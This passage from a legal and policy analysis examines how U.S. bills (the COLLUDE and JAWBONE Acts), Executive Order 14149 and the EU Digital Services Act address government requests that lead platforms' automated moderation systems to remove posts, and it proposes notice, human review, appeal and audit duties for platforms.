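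The ruling is preliminary, and Judge Davila may change his mind after further argument. For now it favors platforms on removals, since he considered judgments like deleting a post as harmful misinformation to be expressive. But part of his reasoning could still weaken their position, because he gave little weight to the companies' decision to rely on predictive models, and a moderation classifier is also a predictive model. It differs from a feed in that it estimates whether a post breaks a rule that people wrote, while a feed estimates what a user will watch.

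*The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, raises the possibility that after Davila's ruling a feed might have neither Section 230 nor First Amendment protection. Some courts have suggested that a platform's own algorithms may fall outside Section 230 because they are the platform's contribution, not the user's. The First Amendment would then be expected to protect them, but the ruling might deny them that protection too.

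If courts decided that removals by AI are not expressive, legislatures would have more room to regulate them, but the woman in Tennessee would still need a law that lets her sue, and Section 230 would still be an obstacle to most state laws. The change could also backfire, because a state that is allowed to order a platform to restore posts about a locked shelter might also be able to order it to delete them, subject only to the rights of the people who wrote them.

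### Obedience as an editorial choice

A company whose agent deletes everything that officials flag could describe this as editorial policy, because deciding to trust a source is a choice about content. Newspapers print official storm warnings without checking the forecast, and a platform may similarly decide that a relief agency knows more about shelters than its own staff do.

A company that removes every post an agency flags has a weaker claim to editorial rights, because it has formed no view of the posts themselves. *Moody* protects choices that rest on "a set of beliefs about which messages are appropriate". This company acts on who is asking, and would delete opposite messages on successive days if the agency's requests changed.

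To avoid being found a state actor in court, the company would have to insist that it made the decisions itself, and so would need to point to a rule it applied. If it said that it only did what the agency asked, it would supply evidence of joint action. A user who reached discovery could use this against the company, but a company can easily avoid the problem by having its agent check each flagged post against some broadly worded rule.

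### Senator Schmitt's bill

Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, wants to penalize platforms for acting on such requests. As Missouri's attorney general, he led the lawsuit that became *Murthy*. The U.S. Senate's *Curtailing Online Limitations that Lead Unconstitutionally to Democracy's Erosion Act* (2025), or COLLUDE Act, is his second bill to do this. When he introduced the first, the Office of Senator Eric Schmitt (2023) said it would strip large technology companies of Section 230 protection if they colluded with the government to censor speech.

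The bill he introduced in January 2025 would remove both (c)(1) and (c)(2) protection from a platform that restricted material because of a message a government body sent only to that platform, if the restriction reasonably appears to suppress "legitimate political speech". Messages from private groups acting at the government's request would count too. The bill has narrow exceptions for law enforcement and national security. The law enforcement exception covers messages that help an agency investigate a crime, but does not mention preventing one.

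The table shows how the bill would probably apply to some ordinary requests.

| Request that leads to a removal | Protection at risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A relief agency privately flags the flood post | Probably | Criticism of an agency is political speech, and neither exception fits |
| A county clerk privately reports a wrong election date | Possibly | The bill does not define "legitimate" political speech |
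| The clerk sends the same correction to the platform and the local newspaper | Probably not | The platform was not the only recipient |
| Police report a threat against a school | Probably not | A real threat is not legitimate political speech |

The bill's best feature, shown in the third row, is that officials who make their requests in public would create no risk for the platform, which gives them a good reason to be open. But the row also shows a loophole, since an official could apparently get the same result by copying a colleague at another agency on the request.

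A cautious company would not study each message this closely. It could stop acting on all reports from officials, including both the clerk's correction and the agency's complaint. Or it could direct officials to the ordinary report button and keep no record of who used it. It would then be very hard to prove that a government message caused a removal, and the bill would have widened the accountability gap.

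The bill would also do less for users than its supporters suggest. Johnson (2026), in *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*, describes it as creating a private right to sue, but the introduced text creates no new claim and only removes a defense. The woman in Tennessee would get past Section 230 and then lose on the terms of service, as Murphy would have. The bigger danger for platforms is that the bill withdraws protection from any provider that breaks its conditions, without limiting the loss to lawsuits about the post in question. Under a literal reading, a single removal could expose a company to defamation claims over everything its users write. A court might well reject that reading, but few companies would want to take the risk.

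Even when no official was involved, another provision would require a platform relying on Section 230(c)(1) to prove that it had not helped create the content at issue.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had praised the JAWBONE Act, opposed Schmitt's bill. The institute said in a release, which Targeted News Service carried on November 17, 2026, that the bill would chill free speech rather than protect it. Roll Call reported that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had promised in September to take up the bill at the committee's next session on legislation. The committee's Republicans approved it on November 18 while the Democrats boycotted the meeting.

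The full Senate has not passed Schmitt's bill, which will expire if it does not become law by January 3, 2027. Democrats will control both chambers from that date, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. If the bill expires, Schmitt, a Republican, would have to introduce it a third time.

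## Proposed limits on officials: lawsuits and public records of requests

Schmitt's bill would penalize a platform for acting on a government request, but not the official who made it. The JAWBONE Act would instead let people sue federal officials who coerce platforms, and would require federal agencies to report what they tell platforms about users' speech. It doesn't cover state or local officials, so a sheriff or a state election office could keep flagging posts without keeping a record.

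Cruz and Wyden introduced the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* in June 2026. The bill is listed as S. 4749 on a September agenda of the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), and the committee adopted an amended version that month.

### What officials could not do

The bill as introduced would bar federal agencies, officers and employees from coercing, or trying to coerce, a platform, broadcaster or AI system provider into taking a "content action". A plaintiff wouldn't have to prove the official's intent if a reasonable person would understand the pressure as aimed at content.

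To coerce means to take a "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action", to threaten one, or to imply that one is possible. The definition sets no minimum size for the harm, which fits Lakier's view that even a small threat is unconstitutional. But it doesn't mention promised benefits. An offer of an easier merger review in return for quick removals would count as coercion only if a court found that it implied harsher treatment for a company that refused, as a court probably would after *Vullo*.

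For a platform, content actions include:

- adding, altering or removing posts or labels
- changing how posts are presented or recommended
- restricting or suspending a user
- changing a moderation policy

The proposal would therefore cover an official who coerced a company into lowering a classifier's threshold, even if the official never named a post. It would also cover an official who coerced a company into keeping posts up.

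The definition for AI systems is narrower. It covers changes to what a system generates and limits on who may use it, but not changes to a policy. This could matter when platforms rent moderation models from a supplier. If an official pressed the supplier to make its model stricter about posts on immigration agents, every platform using the model might remove more of those posts. But the supplier's change would count as a content action only if a court regarded the model's labels as protected expression.

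The introduced text makes exceptions for lawful investigations and enforcement of federal or state law, for action under a warrant, and for instructions about the government's own accounts. Officials who rely on an exception must prove it applies. The first exception does not cover conduct that violates the First Amendment, so a regulator could not escape liability by opening an investigation to punish a company for what it publishes.

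### The eight factors and the flood post

The bill lists eight factors for judging whether an official coerced anyone. Three of them (tone, authority and consequences) match factors that appeals courts already use. The bill omits the courts' remaining factor, whether the recipient perceived a threat. That factor would be hard to apply to a note that only software read. The table applies the eight factors to the relief agency's note.

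| Factor | The agency's note | Does it suggest coercion? |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice and tone | Short and polite | No |
| Federal authority over the recipient | The agency doesn't regulate platforms | No |
| Reference to adverse consequences | None | No |
| Private or public | Private | Perhaps |
| Disclaimer that it lacks legal force | None | Slightly |
| Useful factual statement | It called the post false but gave no evidence | No, if the statement was right |
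| Purpose of aiding compliance with existing law | It cited only the company's policy | Slightly |
| Recipient acted against its own policies | The agent found a rule that seemed to fit | No |

The text does not specify which way the fourth factor counts. Secrecy looks suspicious, but a threat made on television can be more forceful than a private one. Automation matters most for the last factor. If a company's rules are broad, an automated agent told to check flagged posts against them will usually find a rule that applies, and the official can then argue that the platform followed its own policies.

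The note neither threatened nor implied any harm, so the woman in Tennessee would have no right to sue under the bill. The result would be the same if the platform had programmed its agent to obey every flag. The bill lacks a clause like the one in the *Missouri v. Biden* consent decree that forbids agencies to "unilaterally direct" moderation decisions.

### Damages and who would pay them

Anyone harmed by a violation, including the author of a removed post, could sue the agency or the individual official. A winning plaintiff could recover legal costs and compensatory damages, but not punitive damages, and a judge could order the official to correct the violation. The bill would provide the remedy against federal officials that courts have refused to create. Because the agency itself can be sued, the claim could continue after the official leaves. Rosado, for example, could have sought compensation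 for the months her group was offline as well as an injunction.

Most individual officials would pay nothing. The Justice Department would have to defend any employee who wanted its help, and the government would pay the judgment. But if the court found that the employee had acted in a "willful and wanton manner", the employee would have to pay the judgment and reimburse the government for the defense.

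The bill would not let officials claim immunity on the grounds that they sincerely believed a post was unprotected speech. It doesn't otherwise mention qualified immunity, so individual officials would probably still raise it. But the doctrine protects only individuals, which gives plaintiffs a reason to sue the agency.

State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents. The Supreme Court usually does not let states sue the federal government on their residents' behalf, so this would be a new power if courts accept that Congress can grant it.

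### Failed threats, standing and early discovery

Officials would be liable "regardless of whether the censorship succeeds", according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Cruz Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*. This helps platforms most. A company that refuses a demand can sue over the threat alone because its injury, as Lakier explains, is the threatened interference with its editorial choices. But companies seldom sue. The agencies that pressure them may also approve their mergers, audit their taxes or open investigations.

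Users would gain less from the bill. Cruz said it would give standing to people who believe the government harmed their speech, according to Roll Call. Congress can create a right to sue, but it can't remove the Constitution's requirement of a real injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches to a government list that includes terrorists. The Supreme Court held that people whose reports the company had never sent to anyone could not seek damages for the false marking. By the same reasoning, a user whose post stayed up despite an official's threat would usually have no case, and a user whose post came down would still have to link the removal to the official.

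The right to damages removes one obstacle from *Murthy*, the need to show that another removal is likely. The bill could also help a plaintiff find evidence. If the government moved to dismiss, she could ask the judge for up to 30 days of discovery, limited to what she needed to answer the motion. The judge could extend it once, by up to 30 more days, for good cause.

The Cato Institute understands why plaintiffs need early discovery but worries that agencies would have to search their files because of speculative claims. The judge's power to refuse discovery reduces that risk, but it also means that a user with only a removal notice might never get the records. Even if she persuaded the judge, 30 days is a short time to get a log from a platform that isn't a party and may fight the subpoena. She would also still need to know which agency to sue.

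### A public record of requests

The second half of the bill is meant to make such requests visible. Agencies would have to report what their staff tell platforms, broadcasters and AI providers about expression or content rules, whether or not a threat was involved. Telephone calls count as well as emails. The system would work in four steps:

1. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes standards for labeling, storing and sending the records.
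2. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) requires agencies to adopt the standards and sets up a portal.
3. At least every 120 days, each agency sends the portal any communications it has not yet reported. It must make reasonable efforts to find them, including by having employees report their own.
4. OSTP publishes a description of each communication on a searchable website, identifying every express or implied request for a content action.

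OSTP could redact whatever the Freedom of Information Act exempts, but would have to mark each exemption and restore the text once the exemption no longer applied. The leaders of two congressional committees would receive the full record at least once a year.

A website like this could save outsiders a lot of litigation. EFF, which represents the developer of ICEBlock, has had to sue for the government's communications with Apple, Google and Meta about services that report immigration enforcement. But the woman in Tennessee might not recognize her own case on the website, because the description need not link to her post and OSTP might redact her username to protect her privacy. She also would not learn from it what the platform did, because the bill covers only messages from officials, not the replies.

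The larger weakness is that agencies would decide what to leave off the website. The exemptions cover classified information, material about child sexual abuse, and communications that fall under the exceptions for investigations, warrants and official accounts. The government would have to prove in court that an exception applied, but an agency could make that judgment itself when reporting to the website. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, could classify its requests about posts on immigration agents as law enforcement and never report them.

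Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, would check for wrongful omissions at least every two years and send summaries to OSTP and Congress. The Cato Institute points out that the bill lacks a clear punishment for officials who fail to report.

It is also uncertain whether the bill's public record would include messages from the president's closest advisers. The bill borrows a definition of "agency" that includes the Executive Office of the President, but courts have read nearly the same words in the Freedom of Information Act to exclude those advisers. The advisers could still be sued for coercion under the bill.

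Platforms, broadcasters and AI providers could complain through the website about an official who had coerced them. OSTP would have 15 days to pass a valid complaint to Congress and to the inspector general of the official's agency. Users could not file complaints, although they have less to fear from the government than a company that needs its approval for a merger.

### Flags that software sends or receives

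The bill's definition of "communication" includes electronic transfers of "data of any nature". The relief agency would therefore have to report the note it submitted through the platform's form, even though no person at the company read it. To comply, the agency would need a copy of what its employee typed, which it may not currently have.

The bill is less clear about flags from a government's own AI. It covers communications "from an officer or employee". If an employee sets up a program that finds posts about the flood and reports each one, the sensible reading is that the employee sent the reports. An agency could argue that nobody sent them, especially if a contractor ran the software. The bill's lawsuit section counts contractors as employees, but its records section refers to a definition of "employee" that is missing from the introduced text. Congress could fix both problems by covering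 any message sent by or for an agency, including by automated systems.

The gap is smaller for lawsuits because the ban on coercion applies to agencies as well as people. An agency could not avoid liability for a threat by having software send it.

Bulk flagging would also make the website hard to maintain. If a program sent 50,000 flags in a day, OSTP would have to publish a detailed description of each, and the bill as introduced provides no money for the work. OSTP could have a language model write the descriptions, but the public could not check them against the original flags.

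The delay limits how much the record could help a user. The relief agency could wait about 17 weeks to report its note about the flood post, and the bill sets no deadline for OSTP to publish a description. The shelter would probably have closed before the description was published, though the record could still help a historian, a reporter or a plaintiff.

### The committee vote and the dispute over AI

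The Commerce Committee voted 18–10 for the bill on September 16, 2026, with Democrats Brian Schatz, Edward Markey and Jacky Rosen joining the Republicans. In the same vote, the committee adopted Cruz's substitute amendment, which limited the exception for investigations and enforcement to federal law. The introduced version had also covered state law. Under the amendment, an FBI agent who threatened a platform with consequences while helping Tennessee police enforce a state law could no longer rely on that exception.

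Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, supported a remedy for people whose speech the government had limited, but she objected to covering AI providers. Her example was an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. She argued that because the country has no federal standards for AI, no federal law would support the request, and "the employee could be sued".

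Cruz disagreed with this interpretation but promised to work with her on how the bill applies to AI. He has the better argument under the bill's definition as introduced, because a request is unlawful only if it threatens or implies harm. Her example is also imperfect, since the Atomic Energy Act already restricts the sharing of some information about enrichment. But "imply the possibility" of an unfavorable action is vague, and an employee of a department that awards contracts might reasonably worry that a company would take a blunt request as a threat.

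Cantwell proposed an amendment to remove the references to AI providers and the portal for government communications. It would also have required a judge to find that any consent decree in a case under the bill was in the public interest. This requirement deserved more attention, because without it an administration could settle with its political allies on generous terms, at public expense, and bind its successors. The committee rejected the amendment 15 to 13.

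The full Senate had not voted on the bill by early December 2026. Like Schmitt's bill, it will expire in January unless it becomes law first, but Wyden could reintroduce it in a Senate that his party controls. According to Roll Call, the ACLU, FIRE and eight other free speech groups endorsed the bill when it was introduced. The Knight First Amendment Institute also endorsed it.

### A faster public database

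Three years earlier, the Cato Institute's *Shining a Light on Censorship* (Grossman and Shapiro, 2023) had argued that officials should have to disclose their requests about protected speech. Grossman is also an outside lawyer for the NRA. Cato's Will Duffield turned the proposal into a model bill in *Toward a Jawboning Transparency Act* (2023), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

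Duffield's main argument for disclosure is that nobody has to decide first whether a request is persuasion or coercion. Officials would report every request, and others could argue about it afterwards. This suits informal flags especially well, since most contain no threat and would never lead to a successful lawsuit. The Oversight Board's *Why Are Government Social Media Takedown Requests Secret?* also supports publishing requests, because coercion is hard to prove when company executives are likely to testify that they followed their own judgment.

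| | JAWBONE Act as introduced | Duffield's model bill |
|---|---|---|
| What officials report | Communications about expression or content rules | Requests to limit or end service to someone because of protected speech or association |
| Recipients covered | Platforms, broadcasters and AI providers | Any company that provides products or services |
| Deadline to report | Every 120 days | End of the next business day |
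| What the public sees | A description, with no deadline | The official's report without the user's identity, by the end of the next business day after it arrives |
| Notice to the user | None | Through the company |
| Penalty for not reporting | None stated | Discipline, a fine of up to $10,000, or both |

If the relief agency flagged the flood post on a Monday, Duffield's version would require a report to be online by Wednesday. The woman would receive a tracking number she could use to get the part of the report that named her. Unlike the JAWBONE Act, his version would also cover pressure on insurers, like the letters in *Vullo*.

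The JAWBONE Act is broader in a different respect, because it covers more kinds of requests. Duffield's bill concerns requests to restrict a particular person's service, so an official who asked a company to change a rule or a ranking system might not have to report it. The best law would combine Duffield's deadlines and penalties with the JAWBONE Act's wider definition of a reportable request.

### Damages, discretion and internal rules

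Lakier supports public disclosure but wants it to cover state officials too and extend beyond social media. She also recommends that Congress authorize damages against federal officials, as the JAWBONE Act would. Schmitt has proposed a simpler version, separate from his Section 230 bill, that would make federal employees liable for depriving people of First Amendment rights.

A bill by Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, would go much further and forbid federal employees from even asking a provider, publicly or privately, to censor speech. It would probably make the relief agency's polite note illegal, and might also prohibit a correct warning about a false evacuation route, unless an exception applied.

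Lakier thinks it may matter more to reduce the power that makes requests frightening. An agency that can deny a license or delay a merger for vague reasons can pressure companies without threatening them. David Bazelon, a federal judge who reviewed many FCC decisions, thought the main problem was the agency's wide discretion over broadcasters. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Government by Raised Eyebrow* likewise calls the JAWBONE Act a first step that needs structural limits on officials' discretion. Such limits would help even when a request stays secret, but Congress would have to write them into law separately for each agency.

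Agencies can also restrain their own staff. While *Murthy* was pending, the FBI adopted guidelines requiring agents to make clearer to platforms that they are offering advice, not orders. Lakier thinks the guidelines may not survive a change of administration. The Cato Institute has criticized the Justice Department for resisting disclosure of its procedures, which leaves outsiders unable to tell whether anyone follows them.

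An agency could go further and allow only named officials to contact platforms. The White House has long used a similar rule to limit which of its staff may discuss particular cases with the Justice Department. Limiting contact to named officials could keep those who regulate a company from also sending it flags. It would also make records easier to keep, because the agency would know which accounts could submit reports and could prevent its software from using others.

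### Executive Order 14149

President Trump's Executive Order 14149 on federal censorship, signed January 20, 2025, is already in force. It bars federal officers, employees and agents from engaging in or facilitating conduct that would unconstitutionally abridge any American citizen's free speech, and prohibits using federal resources for that purpose. It also directed the attorney general to investigate federal conduct over the previous four years and recommend remedies.

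The order adds little that a user could rely on. It prohibits conduct that the Constitution already prohibits, and it does not explain where persuasion becomes coercion or require anyone to record requests. Like most executive orders, it creates no right enforceable in court, and a president can revoke it at any time. Nine months after Trump signed it, Attorney General Bondi announced that Facebook had removed Rosado's group after outreach from her department.

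Contacts with platforms have continued on other subjects. According to the Cato Institute, a spokesperson confirmed that the Department of Homeland Security was talking to platforms about alleged lies and deepfakes concerning immigration policy. Those talks may have been lawful, but without a record of them, outsiders cannot tell whether the department followed the president's order.

### Would records discourage useful warnings?

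EFF welcomed the JAWBONE Act but warned that treating every contact as unconstitutional would discourage valuable exchanges of information. The Knight First Amendment Institute says officials must remain free to respond to emergencies. A government employee who sees a false evacuation route posted online shouldn't have to consult a lawyer before reporting it.

The Cato Institute answers that publishing a request doesn't punish the official for making it. That is legally correct, but an official may still fear harassment or may not want to draw attention to a rumor that few people have seen. These are reasons to redact names and sometimes to delay publication, but they don't justify keeping no record. An employee could file the report after sending the warning.

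The threat of a lawsuit is more likely than a public database to keep officials silent. No such database existed when CISA stopped forwarding posts, and reporting linked that change to a lawsuit. The JAWBONE Act reduces this risk by paying most employees' judgments and by counting disclaimers and useful facts among its factors. A relief worker could protect herself in two sentences by giving the evidence that the shelter was open and telling the platform that it was free to leave the post up.

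## Proposed duties for platforms: notice, human review, appeal and audit

The woman in Tennessee might eventually learn from a public record of officials' requests that the relief agency had reported her post. But only the platform can restore the post or explain why it agreed with the agency, and outside groups have been asking platforms to take both steps for years.

The most detailed list of these duties is the Santa Clara Principles, which human rights groups and academics drew up in 2018 and expanded in 2021. Twelve major companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, have endorsed the principles. But very few platforms kept their commitments to the original version, according to the principles' website.

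### Identifying government requests

A platform needs to identify government requests before it can give them special care. It could start by putting them in a separate queue, so that the relief agency's form doesn't go to the same software as a neighbor's complaint. EFF used to grade companies on how they reported government requests, and WikiRate, a public database on companies' conduct, reproduces its test for which requests count. A request counts if it comes through official channels, if the sender claims or relies on a government position, or if the company otherwise knows that the sender represents a government.

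After the drill case, the Oversight Board recommended a standard form that would require officials to name the rule, explain how the post broke it and supply evidence before Meta acted. The relief agency's note cited a policy but gave no evidence, so a platform using this form would have sent it back.

Meta agreed only in part. In *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding A Veiled Threat of Violence*, the company described a new contact form for some governments and partners, but called a single global system impractical because local laws and customs differ. It also said it doesn't normally ask anyone, including officials, for evidence, because reviewers can judge the reported content against the rules. That is reasonable for an insult or a nude photograph, where the post is the evidence, but it doesn't help with a factual claim, such as one about a locked door, that reviewers can't verify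 from the post alone.

A separate queue also attracts impostors. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes bad actors using AI to exploit copyright and EU takedown procedures, and faking a note from a relief agency would be no harder. A platform can easily require a government email address or login, but a county clerk who works from a personal account may then give up on reporting a false election date.

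Officials who use the ordinary report button would bypass the queue. A platform could ask anyone who uses the button whether they are reporting on a government's behalf. Some officials might lie, but lying would make it much harder to claim later that the report was routine.

### Human sign-off and a short hold

EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (July 2026) makes eight recommendations, starting with using automation to help human moderators, not replace them. If that meant a person had to approve every removal, it would be extremely expensive for moderation as a whole. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025) reports that the company removed over 790 million items from Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, not counting spam and other content that users get no notice about. At five minutes per item, Facebook would need about 127,000 full-time reviewers.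 At 30 seconds, it would still need about 12,700, and they would have little time to consider each item.

Requiring human sign-off only on government requests would take far less work. The known election reports from 2020 comprise 209 cases and a little over 600 tickets. Even if none overlap, one person spending half an hour on each would finish in about ten weeks.

A human reviewer would have time to check the facts. In the drill decision, the Oversight Board said Meta must evaluate police requests independently and require specific evidence of harm, partly because police may share information selectively. Human sign-off also serves companies' own interests because it helps them avoid being treated as state actors. When the Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta in the vaccine group's lawsuit, it assumed that employees would read flagged posts themselves.

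A stronger duty would be to delay removal when an official informally flags lawful speech about politics or government. The platform would leave the post up for a short time, perhaps an hour, while a reviewer checks it and the author has a chance to respond. Legal orders, intimate images and threats would be exempt. Neither the Santa Clara Principles nor EFF's recommendations include such a delay, but unlike an appeal, it would keep an urgent post up while people can still use it.

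Under the hold, some false posts would stay up longer, and a few of them would hurt people. The flood post is a hard case because the agency would ask for an emergency exception, and if every emergency qualifies, the hold protects nobody during a flood. A label would be a better compromise, since the platform knows little more than the two conflicting claims. It could immediately attach the agency's statement that the shelter is open, so that readers see both claims, and decide about removal later.

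### What the notice should contain

Under the Santa Clara Principles, a notice would identify the post, cite the clause of the platform's rules that it broke and explain how the platform detected it. The notice would also name any government body that flagged the post, unless the law forbids this. The principles call for a second notice where the post used to be, so that readers learn about the removal too.

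The notice for the flood post would only need to state that software removed the post at 4:12 p.m. under the rule on harmful misinformation, that the relief agency had reported it at 4:11, and that the agency had cited no law. The woman would then know whom to ask about the locked door.

SMEX (2026), a digital rights group based in Beirut, made a similar demand of the Oversight Board itself. The Board had announced a case about disabled accounts without disclosing whether Meta's own moderators or software, a user, a trusted partner or a government had first prompted Meta to review the posts. In June 2026 the Board upheld Meta's permanent ban on an Instagram account that had threatened a female journalist but told the company to disclose automation's role in such decisions, according to Particle News' *Oversight Board Upholds Instagram Ban* (2026). Androguider's *Meta's Oversight Board Calls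 for Transparency and Due Process in Account Bans* (2026) reports that the Board wants notices to state the time of the violation, the rule broken, the penalty and how to appeal.

The Oversight Board had made the point about automation in an earlier case. According to the Board's record of its recommendations, Meta reported that it already informed users or had begun to, but published nothing to demonstrate this.

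Meta notifies more people than it used to. In the first quarter of 2025, users received a notice for over 90 percent of eligible removals on Facebook, up from 81 percent a year earlier. On Instagram, the rate rose from 79 to 95 percent. Still, as many as 79 million removals on Facebook that quarter went without a successful notice. Meta notified nearly every user when it blocked content because a government said the content broke local law. But Meta's figures don't distinguish between removals under its own rules that began with a government request and those that began with a user's report.

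Once a platform has recorded the sender at intake, adding the agency's name to the notice takes almost no extra work. Disclosure could, however, alert a suspect or expose an agency employee to harassment. The platform could reduce these risks by naming the agency but not the employee, and by delaying a notice when the agency shows that sending it would endanger someone.

A platform that also wants a language model to write a fuller explanation has reason for caution, because in Chance and Chang's experiment the models' justifications changed more than their decisions did. Facts from the log are safer, if they are correct. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta declined to build tools for correcting notices that cite the wrong rule, saying such errors are infrequent. A user who receives a notice like this will probably spend the appeal arguing about the wrong rule.

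### An appeal to a person

The Santa Clara Principles call for each appeal to be decided by someone who had no part in the original decision and who knows the language and context. Users could submit new information and would receive reasons for the outcome. Platforms would consider faster appeals for time-sensitive political posts and for users who may be targets of an abusive takedown campaign. EFF also wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly.

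In October 2025, the UN's expert on free expression and counterparts from Europe, the Americas and Africa asked for somewhat less. OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* recommends a specific time limit for every appeal, but human oversight only when the context or the severity of the penalty calls for it. Limiting human oversight makes appeals easier to staff, but somebody has to decide which ones depend on context. If software decides, it may miss the cases it misread the first time.

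Without a rule requiring human review, software can handle a case from start to finish. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes a video of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's systems removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score and without human review. In 2026 Meta promised that people would keep "a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts, according to Engadget, but the quoted promise doesn't mention appeals over individual posts.

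After the drill case, the Board asked Meta to let users appeal to the Board when specialist teams remove posts at a government's request. Meta planned to offer users in the EU, Britain and India both an internal appeal and an appeal to the Board. Users elsewhere would be able to appeal only to the Board. American users would therefore depend on the Board, which decides very few of the cases it receives.

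Staffing is the main cost. In February 2024 alone, users filed more than seven million appeals against Meta's removals under its hate speech rules. To spend five minutes on each appeal, Meta would need about 3,500 reviewers for that one category, or about 460 at 40 seconds each. Eight in ten of these users chose a new option to explain their post. Of those, a third said it was a joke and a fifth said they wanted to raise awareness, but reviewers can't weigh many of these explanations in 40 seconds.

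### The rubber-stamp objection

Human review does little if people approve whatever the software or a government official proposes. A tired reviewer with a quota has a strong incentive to agree when a classifier has scored a post at 0.97 and a federal agency has reported it. Platforms complied with 89 percent of the London police's requests about drill music, and people handled at least some of those requests. This objection to human review is largely right at the volume of ordinary moderation.

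It is much weaker for government requests, because a platform can spend half an hour on each one. The platform can also make reviewers less likely to agree automatically. A reviewer could judge the post before seeing the score or the sender, and only then read the agency's evidence. Managers could slip in invented, baseless requests and count how many the reviewers approve. If reviewers approve most of them, the company will know that their sign-off is a formality.

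Rushed appeal reviews may also teach moderation software to repeat reviewers' mistakes. Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' earlier appeal decisions, according to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarizes Financial Times reporting. Some people inside the company reportedly complained that it had too few measures of the models' performance, which Meta disputes.

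The objection would apply again if agencies flagged posts in bulk, because careful reviewers would fall far behind. But if the flags were informal, the platform could let the queue grow and leave the posts up until someone reviewed them.

### Restoring copies and keeping logs

A successful appeal should undo everything that followed from the removal, but Meta's systems have not always done this. A human reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of Meta's banks of banned media, and the software removed copies across Facebook. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 98 percent of the time, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case, so each user had to appeal separately.

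A platform could prevent this by linking every copy to the original decision. After a few successful appeals, software would suspend the match, cancel the penalties and restore the other copies, including those whose owners never appealed. This takes engineering work but few reviewers.

Restoration is possible only if the platform still has the content. Meta's software had deleted the rapper's account before the Board decided the drill case, so the Board asked the company to preserve accounts and posts that its investigations affect. Meta said it was assessing the request and cited technical difficulties and its privacy obligations. Police or private litigants could demand preserved posts that users thought were gone. Keeping content only for a fixed period that covers the time for appeals would limit this privacy risk.

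If platforms logged the government request and the software's settings with each decision, their notices and statistics would no longer omit the official's role. In its response to the drill case, Meta said its new contact form would connect to its tracking tools and improve reporting on government requests, but it has published no worldwide figures.

### Outside audits and researcher access

The Board also asked Meta to check whether its decisions on government requests show systematic bias. Meta at first proposed to continually re-review a random sample of these requests. Its report on the second half of 2025 still listed the recommendation as "assessing feasibility", with the next update due in the third quarter of 2026.

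Measuring errors this way is fairly cheap. If about 10 percent of removals are wrong, a random sample of roughly 860 of them would usually estimate the rate to within two percentage points. One person could review that sample in about 72 hours at five minutes per post. An auditor would need a separate sample for each language or agency it studies, and ideally several reviewers per post, but the cost would still be trivial for a company of Meta's size. The auditor could also rerun decisions without the official's note to see which ones change.

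EFF wants companies to audit their systems regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. It also wants them to audit outside suppliers. Meta reportedly used Google's Gemini for moderation before telling staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. An audit of Gemini would be of little use after such a switch.

Platforms can also change their moderation settings without public notice. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board says this led to the removal of many posts that broke no rule. An auditor with access to the logs would have seen the change immediately.

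Audits are weakened by the fact that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Independent researchers would be a useful check, and the Board wants platforms to give them data on algorithmic moderation. Meta's research tool, the Content Library, covers public posts circulating on its platforms, so it is a poor source for studying removals. A sample of removed posts would be far more useful, but a platform would have to strip out names and restrict access because many of them contain private or abusive material.

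### The Digital Services Act as a working model

The EU has made several of these safeguards law. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, an authority that orders a platform to act against illegal content must identify itself, cite the law and explain its reasons. The platform must tell the affected user about the order and how to challenge it.

When a platform restricts a post on its own initiative, whether for illegality or for breaking its rules, it must give the user a statement of the facts, the rule or law applied, any use of automation and the ways to contest the decision. Spam and similar deceptive bulk commercial content are exempt. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Small companies are exempt from the complaint system. Larger ones must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints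 and may not rely solely on automation, but this rule still leaves room for reviewers who routinely approve automated decisions without examining them.

A user who loses an appeal can go to an independent dispute settlement body that a national regulator has certified. The platform normally pays, and the user pays little or nothing. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also pay for an annual independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

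If the flood had happened in Ireland, the woman would have learned that software removed her post, and a person would have helped decide her complaint. She might still not have learned of the agency's role. A statement of reasons must disclose, where relevant, that the platform acted on a notice of illegal content, but the agency alleged only a breach of the platform's rules. Platforms' reports under the Act count action taken without such a notice as the platform's own initiative, according to a guide by Kieran Maynard. Meta says its EU reports do count member states' requests under its own rules, but a total wouldn't show whether any of those requests concerned her post.

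Many Republicans in Congress would reject the DSA as a model. A House Judiciary Committee staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), accuses the European Commission of weaponizing the law and investigates how foreign rules lead companies to censor speech in the United States. A regulator that can fine a platform has leverage over its content rules. But an American law could copy the DSA's right to appeal without creating a regulator with the Commission's powers.

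### What appeal figures can show

In the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed about 50 million of their own moderation decisions, according to the European Commission. Appeals therefore give many people their posts or accounts back, but the number of reversals doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong, because most users never appeal.

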